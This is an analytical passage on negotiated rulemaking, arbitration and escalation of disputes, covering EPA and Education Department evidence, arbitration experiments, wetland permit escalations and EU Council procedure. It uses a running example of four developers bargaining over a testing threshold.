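Suppose a regulator convenes the four developers from the running example and will impose its own threshold if they fail to agree. If that threshold is anywhere from 20, which A wants, to 80, which D wants, the four cannot agree to change it, because A would veto any increase and D any reduction. To change it, they would have to trade concessions on something else, such as the starting date.

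With a fallback of 10, all four would accept anything up to 30, so a regulator that would be happy with 30 has a reason to propose a draft of 10. The tactic works only if the developers believe the regulator would impose that draft. If they suspect it would really impose 40, C and D will refuse 30 and let the talks fail.

### Whether negotiation saves time

Supporters in Congress promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) tested both promises with records from every federal agency. By the end of 1996, agencies had announced 67 negotiated rulemakings. They had abandoned 13 before any consensus could develop, 19 were pending, and 35 had led to final rules. Those 35 made up less than a tenth of one percent of all final rules since 1983.

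The 35 rules took an average of 835 days from the notice of intent to negotiate to the final rule. The quickest, on drawbridges over the Chicago River, took 179 days. The slowest was an EPA rule to protect farmworkers from pesticides. One party left those talks, and the agency took almost seven years to finish.

Coglianese based his comparison on the EPA, which had completed 12 negotiated rules, more than any other agency. An earlier study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong timed the agency's more substantial rules from the late 1980s and found that four negotiated ones were eleven months faster on average. The advantage shrank when Coglianese counted all 12, and disappeared when he added three unfinished ones, treating them as if the agency had issued them at the end of 1996.

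| EPA rules | Average days | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| All rules in the earlier study | 1,108 | 872 |
| Its four negotiated rules | 778 | 868 |
| All 12 completed negotiated rules | 1,013 | 777 |
| The 12 plus three unfinished | 1,129 | 1,104 |

These averages are sensitive to individual cases and to the choice of starting date. Without the farmworker rule, the average for the 12 completed rules would fall from 1,013 days to 876. Kerwin and Furlong counted from the start of work recorded in internal files, while Coglianese counted from the published notice of intent, which comes after much of the preparation. For the four rules in both studies, his method gives an average about four months shorter. This favours negotiation, which makes the lack of a clear time saving more striking.

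Calendar time is also a poor measure of effort. Staff may set an ordinary rule aside for months while they do other work, but a negotiated rule requires many people to meet. An early EPA report found that the agency's negotiators spent far more time on these rules than managers normally spent on a single rule.

### Whether negotiation prevents lawsuits

Advocates of the Act often said that opponents challenged 80 percent of EPA rules in court. Coglianese traced the figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency, and found no analysis to support it. Court and agency records showed much lower rates.

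| EPA rules | Share challenged in court |
|---|---|
| All rules, 1987–1991 | 26% |
| Significant rules on air pollution and hazardous waste, 1980–1991 | 35% |
| Major rules on the same subjects, 1983–1991 | 57% |
| Negotiated rules | 50% (6 of 12) |
| Major negotiated rules | 75% (3 of 4) |

"Significant" rules are those important enough for the agency's published agenda, and "major" rules are mostly those that cost the economy over $100 million a year. Significant rules are the fairest general comparison for negotiated rules, because agencies do not negotiate routine ones.

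With only 12 negotiated rules, the gap between 35 and 50 percent could easily be chance. If each rule independently had a 35 percent chance of being challenged in court, six or more would be challenged about one time in five. The figures are harder to reconcile with a 1993 government review that put the litigation rate for negotiated rules at 20 percent. At that rate, six or more challenges would occur only about one time in fifty. The evidence that negotiation does not greatly reduce lawsuits is therefore stronger than the evidence that it causes them.

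The individual cases suggest how a consensus can break down. Negotiators on coatings for wood furniture worried that manufacturers would switch to other hazardous chemicals, so they added a list of substances "of potential concern" that the industry was not using. This settled the committee's own disagreement partly by disadvantaging firms that were not represented on it. Three chemical trade associations that had no seat on the committee then sued over the list.

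Members also sued. An asbestos industry group signed a limited agreement on asbestos in schools and later challenged the rule because it did not define a safe level of exposure. ACUS's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2017) uses the asbestos talks as its example of partial consensus. In the talks on cleaner petrol, members reached a deal that one trade report called "nearly litigation-proof", but two oil interests filed lawsuits within ten days of the final rule, and a trucking association that had been left out followed. Venezuela and Brazil also won a case against part of the rule at the World Trade Organization.

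Coglianese argues that negotiation creates disputes that could not otherwise arise. Groups can object to being left out, members can disagree about what they agreed to, and a company that gave something up feels cheated if the agency then changes the text. For example, the oil industry claimed there would be no second phase of nitrogen oxide limits because the petrol agreement didn't mention one, while the EPA thought the omission left it free to act.

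### Harter's objections and Coglianese's replies

Harter called an early version of Coglianese's study "fundamentally flawed" in 1997 and returned to the argument in 2000. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, lists three main objections to his work: that he had mismeasured how long rules took, that he had ignored differences between lawsuits, and that his results mattered little because negotiated rules were better.

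Harter argued that counting from the first notice made negotiation look slow, because some agencies had published proposals long before they decided to negotiate. Coglianese replied that he had counted only from the notice of intent to negotiate. Harter had a stronger case on chemical equipment leaks. Those talks ended before Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, but the EPA then included the result in a much larger rule that it issued in 1994. Coglianese recalculated as if the leaks rule had been finished in July 1990. The three major negotiated air rules still averaged 763 days, compared with 648 for the four major air rules in the earlier study, one of which was negotiated.

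They differ mainly over which period to measure. A committee can reach agreement in months and then wait years for the agency to act. The length of the talks is the better guide to whether negotiation helps people agree. Coglianese's measure is better for judging when the final rule arrives, which is what matters to someone waiting for protection from a chemical and what the promise to Congress was about.

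The dispute over lawsuits is similar. Harter told Congress in 1996 that nobody had ever challenged a negotiated rule that the agency issued intact. Coglianese considered even this carefully worded claim wrong, because outsiders had challenged terms that the committee accepted. But in his own count he treats every petition alike, including those very different from an attempt to overturn a whole rule. The American Water Works Association, for instance, sued over a rule on water testing to keep its options open before a legal deadline, then withdrew after talks with the agency.

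But ordinary rules attract similar filings. Between 1979 and 1990, judges decided only 29 percent of the challenges to EPA rules in the main federal appeals court for such cases, while the parties voluntarily dropped 47 percent. Judges decided two of the six challenges to negotiated rules, so by this rough measure those lawsuits were no milder than the ones over ordinary rules.

Harter's claim about quality is the most important of the three and the hardest to test. Coglianese found no credible evidence for it, but his study does not refute it, because neither the length of a rulemaking nor the number of lawsuits measures whether a rule does more good than harm. Harter's original case for negotiation also focused less on litigation than the later debate in Congress did. He wrote in 1982 that the main benefit of negotiation was to let the parties concentrate on their actual interests, and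 he predicted that some of them would still sue.

### What participants thought

Kerwin and the political scientist Laura Langbein conducted 101 interviews with participants in eight EPA negotiations for their first report, *An Evaluation of Negotiated Rulemaking at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1995). Seventy-eight percent of respondents said the benefits of taking part exceeded the costs. A second phase added about 50 interviews on six ordinary rulemakings.

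In *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, Freeman and Langbein (2000) used both phases to argue that the main advantage of negotiated rulemaking, missed in the debate over time and lawsuits, is a "legitimacy benefit", by which they mean that a rule is more acceptable to the people who helped develop it. Participants in negotiated rules reported learning more, rated the rules more highly and were more satisfied than participants in ordinary ones. Business, environmental and government representatives all reacted more favourably. Two-thirds of those who negotiated thought they had substantially affected the outcome.

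Self-interest explains some of this satisfaction. People rated the process higher when they thought the rule was good for their own organisation, but the advantage of negotiation remained after the researchers allowed for that and for the type of rule and participant. People may also speak well of a process because they put so much work into it. Freeman and Langbein considered this largely unimportant, since participants accepted the rules more readily whatever the psychological reason.

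An earlier comparison from the same project was less favorable to negotiated rulemaking. Coglianese cites a 1997 draft in which 85 percent of participants in negotiated rules and 76 percent in ordinary ones said that their benefits at least equalled their costs, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the higher satisfaction among participants in negotiated rules, because people can enjoy a process more and learn more from it even when taking part requires more from them.

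Smaller and poorer groups found it harder to decide whether to join, and reported a shortage of resources compared with the larger parties. Freeman and Langbein saw no sign that this gave the larger parties undue influence over the result. However, Langbein (2002) found in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation* that negotiated rules might produce more unequal outcomes than ordinary ones, although both methods showed inequality.

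The results also depend on who was interviewed. Seven of the eight negotiations in the first phase had succeeded, and only six of the 101 respondents came from the one that failed. The researchers dropped the farmworker talks because they had trouble finding the participants. The interviews covered only people with a seat in the negotiations, and 35 percent of these respondents said that at least one affected interest did not have a seat.

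The larger problem for both sides of the debate is that agencies choose which rules to negotiate, and by law they are supposed to pick those with few parties and good prospects of agreement. An EPA report described its choices as "second-tier" rules, which implemented programmes instead of setting them up. If these rules would have gone smoothly anyway, a simple comparison makes negotiation look better than it is. Coglianese therefore regards his results as conservative. Freeman and Langbein's adjustments reduce this problem, but they cannot account for unmeasured differences, such as how willing the parties already were to compromise.

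Schuck and Kochevar conclude that the criticism about time and lawsuits holds for some rules but not others. They think negotiation is most useful when the parties are easy to identify and likely to make concessions, and when the ordinary procedure has become very slow. That is a sensible reading of a small sample, but it leaves open what happens when an agency must negotiate whether or not the subject is suitable.

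### The Education Department's committees

In 1992, Congress required the US Education Department to negotiate most rules on federal student aid, so the department cannot save the procedure for easy cases. In the first round under that law, it gave the committee draft rules at the outset, so members knew roughly what to expect if they failed to agree.

The six negotiated rules the department had completed by 1996 took an average of 415 days, less than half the EPA's average, yet the department reported no significant saving of time. Several of the rules ended up in court. In one case, student loan servicers accused the department of breaking promises made during the talks.

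A student aid rule must normally be final by 1 November to take effect the following July, so the department schedules a few committee sessions of several days each and holds final votes at the end. Any member can block consensus by dissenting, but not by abstaining. If consensus fails, the department is free to write its own text.

| Committee and dates | Main subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability and Student Loans, October–December 2021 | Loan repayment and cancellation | Consensus on 4 of 12 issues |
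| Institutional and Programmatic Eligibility, January–March 2022 | Which colleges and courses qualify for aid | Consensus on 2 of 7 issues |
| Student Loan Debt Relief, October 2023–February 2024 | Loan forgiveness | Partial consensus, including on borrowers in hardship |
| Program Integrity and Institutional Quality, January–March 2024 | Accreditation, distance learning and other subjects | Consensus on 1 of 6 issues |
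| Public Service Loan Forgiveness, June–July 2025 | Which employers qualify | No consensus |
| RISE, September–November 2025 | Loan limits and repayment | Consensus |
| AHEAD, December 2025–January 2026 | Grants for short courses, and accountability for graduates' earnings | Consensus on both |

The three committees with a clear count of issues agreed on 7 of 25 issues. Failure to agree seldom stopped the department, which wrote its own rules on many of the disputed subjects, including a new repayment plan and a test of whether career courses leave students with affordable debt. Agreement did not guarantee a rule either. The debt relief committee reached consensus on hardship in February 2024, but the department withdrew the proposal that December, a month before a new administration took office.

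The run of agreements from late 2025 may look like a sharp improvement partly because the tasks were narrower. A law passed in July 2025 had already set total loan limits of $100,000 for most graduate students and $200,000 for those on professional courses, and the RISE committee could not change them. Its most contested job was to decide which courses counted as professional, and the agreed list left out nursing, which angered nursing organisations.

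Members may have voted for that list without liking it. Someone who wanted nursing included had to compare the offer with whatever the department would write alone, and one dissent would have released the department from every concession it had made. That gives members a strong reason to accept a text they dislike, especially if they have won something elsewhere in the package. We cannot distinguish this motive in the votes from real approval, or from the effect of having fewer questions left to settle.

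The 2025 committee on public service loan forgiveness failed to reach consensus, even though its members could see just as clearly that the department would otherwise write its own rule. The programme cancels the remaining debts of people who have worked for governments or charities for ten years. The department wanted the power to exclude employers that it judged to have a "substantial illegal purpose", and in October it issued a rule giving itself that power. Within days, groups of states and cities sued to block the rule. Opponents who expected a court to strike it down could dissent without assuming that the department's text would stand.

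In the running example, the prospect of a court case can weaken a regulator's threat in the same way. Suppose the fallback is 10 again, but the four developers think there is an even chance that a court will strike it down and leave no standard, in which case each would lose 25 points. D's expected loss from failure drops from 70 points to 47.5, so it will accept nothing below 32.5. A's rises from 10 to 17.5, so it will accept anything up to 37.5. The bargaining zone becomes narrower and laxer, shifting from between 10 and 30 to between 32.5 and 37.5.

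## How the prospect of a higher decision-maker changes bargaining

When an Education Department committee fails to agree, the department writes the rule itself. Many other bodies let deadlocked members escalate a dispute to someone more senior or to an outsider. Members who know this can happen may change what they offer, so an escalation path can affect a text even if nobody uses it.

### The forms of escalation

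| Who receives the dispute | Whose interests they represent | Whether they can end it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Each party's own superiors | That party's | No, the superiors must agree with each other |
| The body's board | The body's, or those of the members that appoint the board | Yes, if the body's rules say so |
| A neutral arbitrator | Neither party's | Yes, if the ruling is binding |
| A public authority | The public's, as the authority sees them | Yes, within its legal powers |

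When a dispute between two firms is sent to their superiors, the superiors have to negotiate it again because neither has power over the other. A board, arbitrator or authority can instead issue a ruling.

The rules also have to specify who may escalate. If one party can escalate alone, it can threaten the others with a ruling it expects to like. If the parties must escalate jointly, any party that is content with the deadlock can refuse.

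A ruling may be binding or advisory. Even an advisory ruling can help parties who can't choose among several acceptable deals. In the running example, a recommendation of 35 would give A and C, who both accept anything from 25 to 45, an obvious threshold to agree on. It would do little for A and D, because there is no threshold they both accept.

Escalation differs from an appeal, which challenges a decision already made, often because the decision-maker did not follow the procedure. It also differs from mediation, in which an outsider helps the parties reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. *Alternative Dispute Resolution* (Mnookin, 1998) lists mediation and arbitration as separate ways of settling disputes outside the courts, alongside hybrids of the two.

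### Four developers and an expected ruling

Suppose the four developers can send their dispute to an arbitrator whose ruling binds them all. They expect the ruling to be 35, and each would lose 10 points to fees, time and delay by escalating. Under unanimity, each developer compares what it would lose under a proposal with what it would lose by escalating.

| Developer | Preferred t | Loss from a ruling of 35 | Loss including the cost of escalating | Thresholds it accepts |
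|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | 25 | Up to 45 |
| B | 30 | 5 | 15 | 15 to 45 |
| C | 50 | 15 | 25 | 25 to 75 |
| D | 80 | 45 | 55 | 25 or more |

All four developers now accept any threshold from 25 to 45, although they could not agree on one when failure meant no standard. The bargaining zone extends 10 points either side of the expected ruling because each developer would lose 10 by escalating. If the loss were 3, the zone would run from 32 to 38. If they lost nothing by escalating, they could agree only on 35, since A and B would refuse anything higher and C and D anything lower. The arbitrator would then in effect have set the threshold, even though the developers would still be free to negotiate.

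Where members expect the ruling to fall matters just as much. If the developers expected 60 instead of 35, the zone would run from 50 to 70, even though their preferences were the same. A member might therefore gain more by influencing the choice of arbitrator than by arguing about the text.

Members who could already agree are under less pressure to do so when they would lose little by escalating. If escalating takes 10 points from each member, the zone of agreement between A and C alone stays the same. If it takes only 3, the zone shrinks to between 32 and 38, and A and C each lose only 3 points by failing to settle at 35, compared with 10 before.

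The developers would also disagree about whether to escalate. With no standard, each loses 25 points. Escalating would reduce B's loss by 10 points, increase D's by 30, and leave A's and C's unchanged. B would therefore have reason to escalate if any one developer could do so, but D would refuse if all four had to consent.

D could also ignore the ruling, just as it could ignore a standard adopted over its objection. It loses 45 points by complying, so the calculation above holds only if it would lose at least that many by leaving the body.

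### Splitting the difference

So far the ruling has not depended on what the developers propose. Now suppose A and C take their dispute to an arbitrator who always chooses the midpoint between their last offers. If A asks for 20 and C for 50, the ruling is 35. If A raises its offer to 30 and C stays at 50, the ruling is 40, so A's concession has moved the ruling 5 points in C's favor.

Each side does better by exaggerating if the arbitrator chooses the midpoint between the two demands. On a scale from 0 to 100, A would ask for 0 and C for 100, and the arbitrator would choose 50, which is exactly what C wants. The procedure looks even-handed but favours the party whose real preference is closer to the middle of the scale.

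The tendency to concede less because a third party may decide is called the chilling effect. Kritikos (2005), in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, traces the argument to a 1966 article by Stevens and describes the economic historian Knut Borchardt's controversial claim that German unions in the late 1920s demanded excessive wage increases while employers offered none. Arbitrators split the difference, so the unions could win half of whatever they asked for.

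Parties can still agree when they expect an arbitrator to split the difference. If A and C both expect a ruling of 50 and each would lose 10 points by going to arbitration, both will accept anything from 40 to 60. But neither wants to concede first, because the arbitrator will use that concession as the starting point if the talks fail. A standards body could reduce this problem by not telling the arbitrator what the parties offered during the talks.

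Real arbitrators may not behave this mechanically. *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes* points out that the offers could depend on the expected ruling, rather than the ruling on the offers. If A and C know that an arbitrator favours 35, A might offer 28 and C 42, and the ruling would look like a compromise even if the arbitrator had ignored both offers. In Farber and Bazerman's model, from *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, an award depends partly on the offers and partly on what the arbitrator thinks appropriate given the facts. The weight on each depends on the quality of the offers, measured by the difference between them. If arbitrators pay less attention to offers that are very far apart, exaggerating helps a party only up to a point.

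### Final-offer arbitration

In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can impose any outcome, including a compromise. Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration, in which each party submits one offer and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. An extreme offer is then more likely to lose, so Stevens hoped the parties would moderate their offers and settle more often. Baseball has used the method for salary disputes since the 1970s, and since 2022 US law has applied it to some disputes over medical bills.

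Henry Farber worked out in 1980 what the parties should offer. Suppose A and C are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result. They don't know which threshold the arbitrator considers right, but think it is equally likely to be anywhere from 25 to 45. The arbitrator will choose the offer closer to that threshold.

If A offers a and C offers c, the arbitrator chooses A's offer whenever the threshold it considers right is below the midpoint, (a + c)/2. The probability of this is

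P = ((a + c)/2 − 25)/20.

The average threshold is Pa + (1 − P)c, which simplifies to

35 + [(a − 25)² − (45 − c)²]/40.

A wants the average to be as low as possible. A's offer affects only the first square, which is smallest at a = 25, whatever C offers. C wants the average to be as high as possible and does best with c = 45. They therefore make offers at opposite ends of the range, and each has an even chance of winning. In the table, C's offer stays at 45 and A's varies.

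| A's offer | Chance that A wins | Average threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37.5% | 35.6 |
| 25 | 50% | 35.0 |
| 30 | 62.5% | 35.6 |
| 35 | 75% | 37.5 |

If A makes the most reasonable-looking offer, 35, it wins three times out of four but gets a worse threshold on average, because the better odds do not make up for what it concedes. Final-offer arbitration penalises offers outside the range the arbitrator might favour, but it does not bring the two sides together.

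In final-offer arbitration, a risk-averse party, which would accept a slightly worse average outcome to avoid a gamble, makes a more moderate offer and wins more often. Ashenfelter and Bloom, in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, used this to explain why police unions in New Jersey won a high proportion of final-offer cases. They found that the arbitrators were impartial and applied the same standards as in conventional arbitration, but the unions appeared considerably more risk-averse than the employers. Although the unions won often, wage increases were lower on average than under conventional arbitration. How often each side wins is therefore weak evidence of whether an arbitrator is biased.

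The effect of either method on the deals that parties reach on their own matters most for a committee. Crawford (1982) showed in *Compulsory Arbitration, Arbitral Risk and Negotiated Settlements* that if the parties know exactly what the arbitrator will favour, both methods have the same effect under very general conditions. If the parties are uncertain, final-offer arbitration can be riskier. In the example, it always produces a threshold 10 points away from 35, while a conventional ruling would be 5 points away on average. This extra risk gives risk-averse parties more reason to settle. But final-offer arbitration is not always riskier, because it rules out awards more extreme than the offers.

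Crawford raised a different objection in 1979. In a passage that Kritikos quotes, he wrote that bargainers come to "reveal their perceptions of the arbitrator" instead of their own preferences. This would be a loss for a technical committee, which needs to learn what each member can accept and why.

### Arbitration in the laboratory

In most of these models, the parties should settle near the expected ruling and save the cost of arbitration. In experiments, they often fail to settle, and they fail more often when an arbitrator is available.

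*An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990) drew the arbitrator's "fair" awards from the same distribution under each procedure, so the arbitrator's views could not explain differences in the results. Disputes were much rarer when there was no arbitrator and bargainers who failed to agree lost the whole sum. They were also rarer when conventional awards were more variable, which suggests that the bargainers disliked risk. Final-offer arbitration did not reduce disputes. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) reports that the dispute rate in the 1990 experiment was 10 percentage points lower under conventional arbitration than under final-offer arbitration.

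The comparison between the two methods was flawed because bargainers received different information about the arbitrator. Those in the conventional treatment saw 100 earlier draws of the arbitrator's preferred award, while those in the final-offer treatment saw pairs of offers and which one had won. Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, suspected that this difference made the final-offer arbitrator seem more predictable. He gave everyone the same kind of information about the arbitrator and had 48 pairs of students divide $2 in each of 20 rounds. Disputes were again rarest without arbitration and more common under final-offer than conventional arbitration, but the evidence for the gap between the two methods was weak, as it was statistically significant in only one of his two regressions.

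Dickinson also tested a hybrid that should, in theory, make offers converge. If the arbitrator's preferred award lies between the two offers, the offer closer to it wins. Otherwise, the arbitrator imposes the preferred award. The hybrid had the highest dispute rate, though not significantly higher than under final-offer arbitration.

The table gives the share of negotiations that ended without a voluntary agreement in three other experiments.

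| Experiment | No arbitrator | Conventional | Final-offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolton and Katok, first six rounds | 18% | 37% | Not tested |
| Bolton and Katok, last six rounds | 7% | 22% | Not tested |
| Kritikos | About 10% | About a third | Slightly above the rate with no arbitrator |
| Dorobiala and colleagues, talks before offers | Not tested | 41% | 56% |
| Dorobiala and colleagues, talks after offers | Not tested | 41% | 37% |

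In *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, Bolton and Katok (1998) had pairs divide 100 chips, with an arbitrator's award giving each person at most 50 chips, and 45 on average. Settling on an equal split was obviously the better choice, since no award could give either person more. Even so, more than a third of the early negotiations went to the arbitrator.

Bolton and Katok kept the same partners together for 12 rounds and found that pairs learned from their disputes. Having an arbitrator slowed this learning, although the difference was not statistically significant in every version of their analysis. Earlier writers had described a "narcotic effect", in which parties who use arbitration come to depend on it. Bolton and Katok argue that people who can rely on an arbitrator have less reason to learn how to settle.

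Kritikos objects that a computer drawing random awards cannot produce the original chilling effect, because nobody can influence the computer by holding out. Experiments with computerised arbitrators show a different reason for disputes, which is that people settle less often when failing to agree does them less harm. With human arbitrators, Kritikos found a different ranking of the procedures. Conventional arbitration raised disputes from about a tenth of negotiations to a third, but final-offer arbitration raised them only slightly, and equal splits doubled to 80 percent. These results fit Stevens's argument better than the computerised experiments do. They also fit Crawford's complaint, because negotiators under final-offer arbitration adjusted to the award they expected.

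The timing of the talks may matter as much as the arbitration method. Dorobiala and colleagues ran 1,530 negotiations in which one party knew the facts of the case better than the other. When the parties had to finish talking before they submitted final offers, 56 percent of negotiations ended in a dispute. When they submitted their offers first and could still settle afterwards, the rate was 37 percent, close to the 41 percent under conventional arbitration. The American Arbitration Association's default rules also let parties settle after they exchange offers, which they do two weeks before the hearing. Most earlier experiments allowed no talks after the offers, so they are a poor guide to final-offer arbitration under those rules.

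### Why people expect to win

Optimism can explain some of the disputes. If A expects a ruling of 30, C expects 40, and each would lose 10 points by escalating, A will accept anything up to 40 and C anything from 30 up, so they can still settle. If A expects 25 and C expects 45, 35 is the only number both will accept. In general, they can settle only if the gap between the rulings they expect is no larger than their combined loss from escalating.

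In other experiments with 30 pairs, Dickinson asked bargainers what award they thought the computer arbitrator would consider fair. Those who wanted a low number expected 466 on average, and those who wanted a high one expected 524. The true average in the experiment described above was 500. Dickinson concludes that showing people an arbitrator's past awards will probably not lead them to the same expectation. If a committee publishes its earlier rulings, members on both sides may therefore still believe the next one will go their way.

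This also complicates the case for making escalation easy. It helps rescue a committee from a real deadlock, but even mild optimism about the outcome is then enough for members to escalate a dispute they could have settled.

### Whether superiors can settle what delegates cannot

Arbitration theory covers only part of what happens when delegates pass a dispute to their own superiors, who have to reach a deal instead of issuing a ruling. If A's chief executive wants a threshold of 20 and D's wants 80, just as their delegates do, the bargaining zone will still be empty, because seniority alone does not change what a firm loses from a rule.

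Superiors can, however, trade across more issues. The earlier package that brought A and D together at 50 depended on concessions over testers and starting dates, which superiors can make but delegates with authority only over the threshold cannot. Executives may also control matters outside the committee, such as a licence or a joint project. This also gives them an advantage over an arbitrator. Bolton and Katok note that a good multilevel wage schedule may require detailed knowledge of what management and the union each want, which the parties have strategic reasons to hide from an arbitrator.

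Escalating also takes up superiors' scarce time. In the example, a greater burden of escalating widens the range of deals that delegates prefer to it. An executive who is hard to reach can therefore encourage agreement without intervening, provided that delegates treat using the executive's time as a burden.

Delegates may not act in their firm's interest. Suppose C offers A's delegate a threshold of 42, and escalating to the arbitrator would again mean an expected ruling of 35 and a further loss of 10 points. A loses 22 points if the delegate accepts and 25 if the delegate escalates, so the delegate should accept. But colleagues may blame the delegate for conceding so much, while nobody will blame them for the result if someone more senior decides. Escalating protects the delegate but leaves the firm 3 points worse off. The same motive can make delegates less willing to concede to each other,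 because a delegate who expects executives to settle midway between the two sides has a reason to leave concessions to them.

The higher decision-maker may also know too little to decide well without help. An executive who has an hour to settle a dispute about a dangerous-capability test will depend on the delegate's briefing, which the delegate can use to defend the position that caused the deadlock. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. In their terms, the executive has formal authority, but the delegate may keep much of the real authority.

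Another strand of organisational economics treats a hierarchy as a way to use scarce knowledge. In Luis Garicano's model, workers handle common problems and pass the rare, difficult ones to people who know more. This describes a hospital or a repair service better than a standards committee, where the delegates are often the experts and their superiors have wider authority rather than more knowledge. If A and D disagree about what a test score means, their executives are unlikely to know better than the engineers. But when the dispute is only about how much risk or cost to accept, executives can make a choice that the engineers have no authority to make.

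Superiors may also have different priorities from their delegates. A delegate who has spent two years defending one design may care about it more than the firm does, and an executive may see that a quick agreement is worth more than winning the point. In that case, a deal acceptable to all the firms already existed, and escalation helps them find it. The benefit disappears if executives have publicly committed themselves to a position, because conceding would then hurt them more than it would have hurt their delegates.

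## Escalation to senior officials and executives in practice

Few organisations publish what happens to the disputes their staff pass upwards. The American procedure for disputed wetland permits is an exception, with records of individual cases going back to 1985.

### Wetland permits

Anyone who wants to fill in a wetland in the United States generally needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers under section 404 of the Clean Water Act. The EPA reviews applications and sometimes objects to a permit that the Corps intends to issue. Section 404(q) requires the Army and the EPA to have an agreement to minimize delays, and the current one dates from August 1992. The EPA's *Clean Water Act Section 404(q) Coordination and Resolution Process* sets out the steps.

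| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that the project may do unacceptable harm | EPA regional office | Before public comment closes |
| Second letter, stating that it will | Head of the EPA region | 25 days after comment closes |
| Notice that the Corps intends to issue the permit anyway | Corps district engineer | 5 days from the proposed decision |
| Request to EPA headquarters | Head of the EPA region | 15 days from the notice |
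| Request to the Army | EPA's assistant administrator for water | 20 days |
| Ruling | Assistant Secretary of the Army for civil works | 30 days |
| Choice whether to begin a veto | EPA | 10 days |

The last four steps take at most 75 days if everyone meets the time limits. The Corps withholds the permit while headquarters reviews the case. The Assistant Secretary can then let the district proceed, with or without case-specific guidance, or take over the decision.

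The EPA can use this path only for a project that would do "substantial and unacceptable" harm to an aquatic resource of national importance. It judges case by case which waters qualify, though the Corps may disagree. The Interior Department has a parallel agreement and had made 16 requests under it by January 2009, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *404(q) MOA Elevation Requests* (2009).

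The Assistant Secretary is not a neutral arbitrator, because the Corps is part of the Army. But the EPA can itself prohibit the use of a site under section 404(c), a power usually called its veto. Blumm and Mering, in *Vetoing Wetland Permits Under Section 404(c) of the Clean Water Act*, describe a developer, Russo, that had already filled 44 acres when it applied for a permit. The EPA wanted more compensation for the lost wetlands and asked the Army to review the case. The Assistant Secretary refused, and the EPA vetoed the permit in 1988.

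By June 2024, EPA regions had sent 20 cases to their headquarters under the 1992 agreement. Headquarters settled nine with the Army before a referral was needed and referred the other 11. The Corps authorises about 60,000 activities a year under section 404, so the Army received roughly one case for every 175,000 activities. This exaggerates how rare escalation is, because only individual permits can be escalated and most activities go ahead under general permits, which the Corps issues in advance for whole categories of work. If one activity in twenty needed an individual permit, the rate would still be only about one in 8,700. An older EPA fact sheet also shows a low rate, with 20 requests to the Army from 1982 to 2005 against an estimated 1.58 million applications.

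The 11 cases are unevenly spread over time. EPA's *Chronology of CWA Section 404(q) Actions* dates seven of them between December 1992 and November 1994. Three more went to the Army between 4 December 2000 and 19 January 2001, the last weeks of the Clinton administration, and the only one since was in 2009. Serious disagreements about wetlands are unlikely to have come in such bursts, so the willingness of the EPA's leaders at the time to escalate probably mattered too.

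The chronology also shows that the Army nearly met its time limit. The EPA withdrew one of the 11 requests within a month. The Army answered nine of the other ten within 33 days of the date on the EPA's letter, and the tenth after 55 days. In four cases the district received further guidance two to five months after the request. The chronology may be incomplete for the 1980s, because it omits the Russo case.

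### A phosphate mine in North Carolina

In November 2000, Potash Corporation of Saskatchewan applied for a permit to extend an open-pit phosphate mine beside the Pamlico River. Its preferred plan would have affected 5,623 acres of wetland. Talks with the Army Corps of Engineers and state and federal agencies reduced this to 3,961 acres. The EPA thought the company could avoid more of the wetland, and on 3 April 2009 it escalated the dispute by asking the Army to review the permit.

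EPA's *PCS Phosphate 404q Decision and Documents* (2009) includes the advice the Army received and the Army's reply. Corps headquarters supported its district and denied that the wetlands were nationally important. On 6 May the acting Assistant Secretary, Terrence Salt, likewise found the harm neither substantial nor unacceptable. But he told the Corps to spend ten more days with the company and the federal agencies looking for ways to spare the headwaters of three creeks.

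| | Before escalation | After escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Wetland directly affected | 3,961 acres | 3,909 acres |
| Streams directly affected | 25,727 feet | 22,435 feet |
| Avoided land on the site under permanent legal protection | 174 acres | 598 acres |

In a letter of 17 June, the EPA accepted the revised permit and decided against a veto "at this time" (EPA, 2009). The changes spared about 111 acres, counting dry land, or roughly a quarter of the 450 that the EPA had asked for after it escalated. The company also agreed to improve how it restored mined land. The EPA still had doubts about the Corps's economic analysis and the effect on the creeks, and it left open a veto if monitoring revealed unacceptable harm.

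The EPA lost the ruling but still got concessions from the extra talks, which took place while a veto was still possible. The ordinary talks before the escalation had saved far more wetland, 1,662 acres compared with 52. But the 52 acres spared in 2009 were concentrated around creeks that serve as fish nurseries, so acreage understates their value. Some of the earlier concessions may also have been made because everyone knew the EPA could escalate, though the records can't show how many.

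Escalation also happens over smaller stakes. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers analysed a 2001 escalation over a ski area at Breckenridge, Colorado, where the permanent damage covered 0.70 acre.

### Ambassadors and ministers in the European Union

In the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments negotiate laws, escalation is routine. A proposal goes first to a working party of national officials, then to a senior committee, usually the ambassadors' committee known as Coreper, and finally to the ministers. The same governments are represented at each level, so the senior officials or ministers who receive a dispute still have to agree among themselves. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency sets the agendas, and so largely controls when a proposal moves up. The first reading of a law has no fixed time limit. The Basel Committee on bank regulation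 also has a more senior body above it.

EU ministers formally adopt even the laws they never discuss, which makes it hard to tell who decides. Häge (2008), in *Who Decides in the Council of the EU*, explains that files needing no discussion appear on the ministers' agenda as "A-points", which they approve all at once at the start of a meeting. Researchers therefore have to find out which files the ministers discussed.

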